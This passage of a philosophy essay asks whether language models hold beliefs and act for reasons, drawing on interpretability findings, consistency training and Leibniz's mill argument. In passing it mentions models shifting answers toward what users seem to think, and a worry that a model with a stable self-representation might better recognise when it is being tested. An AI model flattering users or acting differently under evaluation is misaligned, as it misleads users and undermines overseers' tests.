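The best evidence that models have something like beliefs comes from cases where separate pieces of information combine. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it answered "Austin", its features for Texas became active, although the prompt never mentioned Texas. When they replaced those features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Unlike whatever controlled the catcher's running, the model's information about Dallas combined with other information, in this case about capitals.

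However, models can be very inconsistent. Pres and colleagues, arguing for consistency training, describe models that learn a fact in one direction but can't use it in the other, and models whose answers shift towards what the user seems to think. If beliefs are dispositions, a disposition that disappears when someone rephrases the question is a poor candidate for a belief. People are inconsistent too, so this is partly a matter of degree. A model might also have stable beliefs about Texas and none about itself.

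The training that Pres and colleagues recommend could therefore change the answer. They consider the objection that strong pressure towards consistency would encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself and its tendencies. Some researchers worry that such a model might be better at recognising when someone is testing it. It would also be a better candidate for having beliefs about itself.

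Šekrst offers a different argument, which goes back to Leibniz. If we could enlarge a model and walk around inside it, we would see activations and circuits, but no reason written out as a sentence. That is true, but we wouldn't find such a sentence in a brain either. The argument counts against the view that acting for a reason requires one, but neither Anscombe nor Dennett held that view.

Whether the model believes that it carried the one depends on what we mean by "belief". In the thin sense, it may believe this if it says so consistently and would defend the claim when challenged. In Piccinini's thicker sense, it would need an internal state that represents it as having carried the one, and researchers tracing the sum have not found one. The belief would not help explain why the model answered 95 in either sense.

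We can explain much of what a model does by giving reasons, even before we settle whether they were the model's own reasons. The model answered 95 rather than 2,124 because the user asked it to add the numbers rather than multiply them. The request is a reason why the model gave that answer, whether or not it was the model's own reason for giving it.
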